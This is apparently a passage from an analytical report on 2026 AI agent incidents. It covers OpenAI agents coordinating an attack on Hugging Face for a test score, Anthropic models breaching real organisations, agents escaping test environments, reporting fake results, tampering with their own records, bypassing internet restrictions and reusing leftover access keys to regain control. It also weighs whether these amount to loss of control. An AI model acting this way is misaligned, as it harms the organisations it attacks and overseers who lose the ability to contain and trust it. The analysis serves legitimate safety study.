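The three investigators acknowledge that their work has limits. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed to the questions in advance, and could remove confidential details. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident they would have. The number of messages is therefore more certain than any account of the agents' motives.

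### Anthropic's tests and the Medicare portal

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and a malicious software package that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The incidents affected far fewer systems than a typical criminal attack, but the earliest test was in April, about three months before the disclosure.

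An incident involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, raised the same problem for the Australian government, which learned about it only months later. A government can't check its systems, warn patients or demand changes from the developer until it knows about an incident. Hugging Face discovered its intruders within days, but it is a technology company with engineers who watch its servers, and many public agencies don't have such engineers.

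METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from the big developers went against what users wanted, escaped from tests or reported fake results, according to The Decoder. Nobody knows how many millions of tasks agents completed without trouble over the same period, so the count can't be turned into a rate. It also covers only incidents that someone noticed and reported.

### Pauses in training

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. In August it announced a two-week pause in some training of newer models and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements but kept some smaller runs on hold. Anthropic said in August that it had halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

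Despite the new requirements, an agent in another OpenAI training run got around restrictions on its internet access on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

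Pauses like these are expensive for a company in a close race, so they are better evidence of concern than a press statement. But the companies chose when to stop and will choose when to resume, and nothing obliged a competitor to stop at the same time.

### The case for alarm

The agents at OpenAI organised themselves on a scale that nobody had planned. One of them sent hundreds of assignments to others. Agents claimed ownership of projects, vetoed one another's plans and, after a case of mistaken identity, began signing messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them. This didn't always work well, as when one agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal and then went ahead. But the group reached some milestones that the investigators think no single agent could have.

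Hundreds of agents attacked another company for the sake of a test score, so it is hard to trust agents with more important goals, such as winning a contract or a war. Agents also tampered with their own records in at least 7% of the transcripts. The cases investigators found were small experiments meant to fool the scoring system, not people, but the same technique could make an investigation much harder.

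Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. Delays in discovering incidents are just as worrying. A victim discovered the Hugging Face attack before the company whose agents had carried it out did, and in Australia the government was months behind.

Training may also have encouraged the behaviour. Agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving notes for one another in May, and the research model was in training while this was possible. If agents that shared information did better at their tasks, training would have rewarded sharing, though OpenAI's account doesn't establish that this happened.

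### The case for calm

Most of these were hacking tests with the usual protections switched off, so the agents' hacking isn't surprising. OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products would have detected the attack. Wijk and colleagues think filters would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they didn't test this. The research model was never intended for release.

Misconfigured tests also explain much of the agents' behavior. The agents would have had less reason to cheat if their tasks had been solvable, and less opportunity if their internet access had been firmly limited. But customers also give agents impossible tasks and set up their computers badly, so similar behavior could occur in ordinary use.

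The agents' goals were narrow. The best available evidence links the Hugging Face attack to how the test was scored rather than to an attempt to gain power. Several agents at OpenAI agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs because the results might help other agents, although the usual theory also predicts that agents will avoid being shut down. Agents willing to sacrifice themselves for a group could still be dangerous in a different way.

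People also regained control in each of these incidents, so none meets a definition of loss of control that requires the loss to last. AISI regained control about an hour after its alert. OpenAI stopped the tests within about a day of its July alert, deleted 22 administrator accounts that models had created and began rebuilding the affected systems. Companies disclosed embarrassing details, let in outside investigators and answered questions from legislators.

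However, OpenAI did little to end the Hugging Face attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators don't know why, but suspect that an outside process ended the agents' runs. Hugging Face then locked out the rest, and OpenAI responded a week later.

### How far this is from losing a state

AI agents controlled some of Hugging Face's servers for a few days. A state has police, courts, tax offices and an army, and most of these still rely on people who can notice that something is wrong and refuse to cooperate. Even an agent with full access to a tax ministry's computers couldn't make the police enforce its demands. Officials could disconnect the computers and return to paper, at great cost.

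The agents also ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, so OpenAI could stop them once it knew what they were doing. Agents running an open-weight model on stolen or rented computers in several countries would be much harder to stop. If such agents kept running for weeks despite serious efforts by companies and governments to shut them down, that would be far stronger evidence of loss of control than a break-in that ended in days.

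One event came a little closer to this. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found access keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control of the compromised service. The later agents didn't need to share a plan with the earlier ones or run at the same time. Stopping a group of agents may therefore not be enough if later agents can find what they left behind.

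Researchers could test some of this more directly by building a simulated ministry with the safeguards a real one would use, giving agents ordinary work there, and ordering them to stop halfway through. They could measure whether the agents complied, whether any hid copies of themselves or their access, and how long the staff took to regain control. Hundreds of runs in which agents stopped promptly would be good evidence for the calmer reading. If agents often resisted and skilled staff couldn't remove them, the alarmed reading would be much more convincing, even though the ministry was simulated.

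To show that a state itself was at risk, an incident would have to disrupt something the government couldn't do without, such as paying soldiers or collecting taxes, and officials would have to try to take back control and fail. If they could restore the service from backups over a weekend, the incident would be a serious security failure, but it wouldn't mean the state had been lost.

None of these incidents is evidence about gradual disempowerment, because a government agency can become completely dependent on AI even if no AI agent ever disobeys it.
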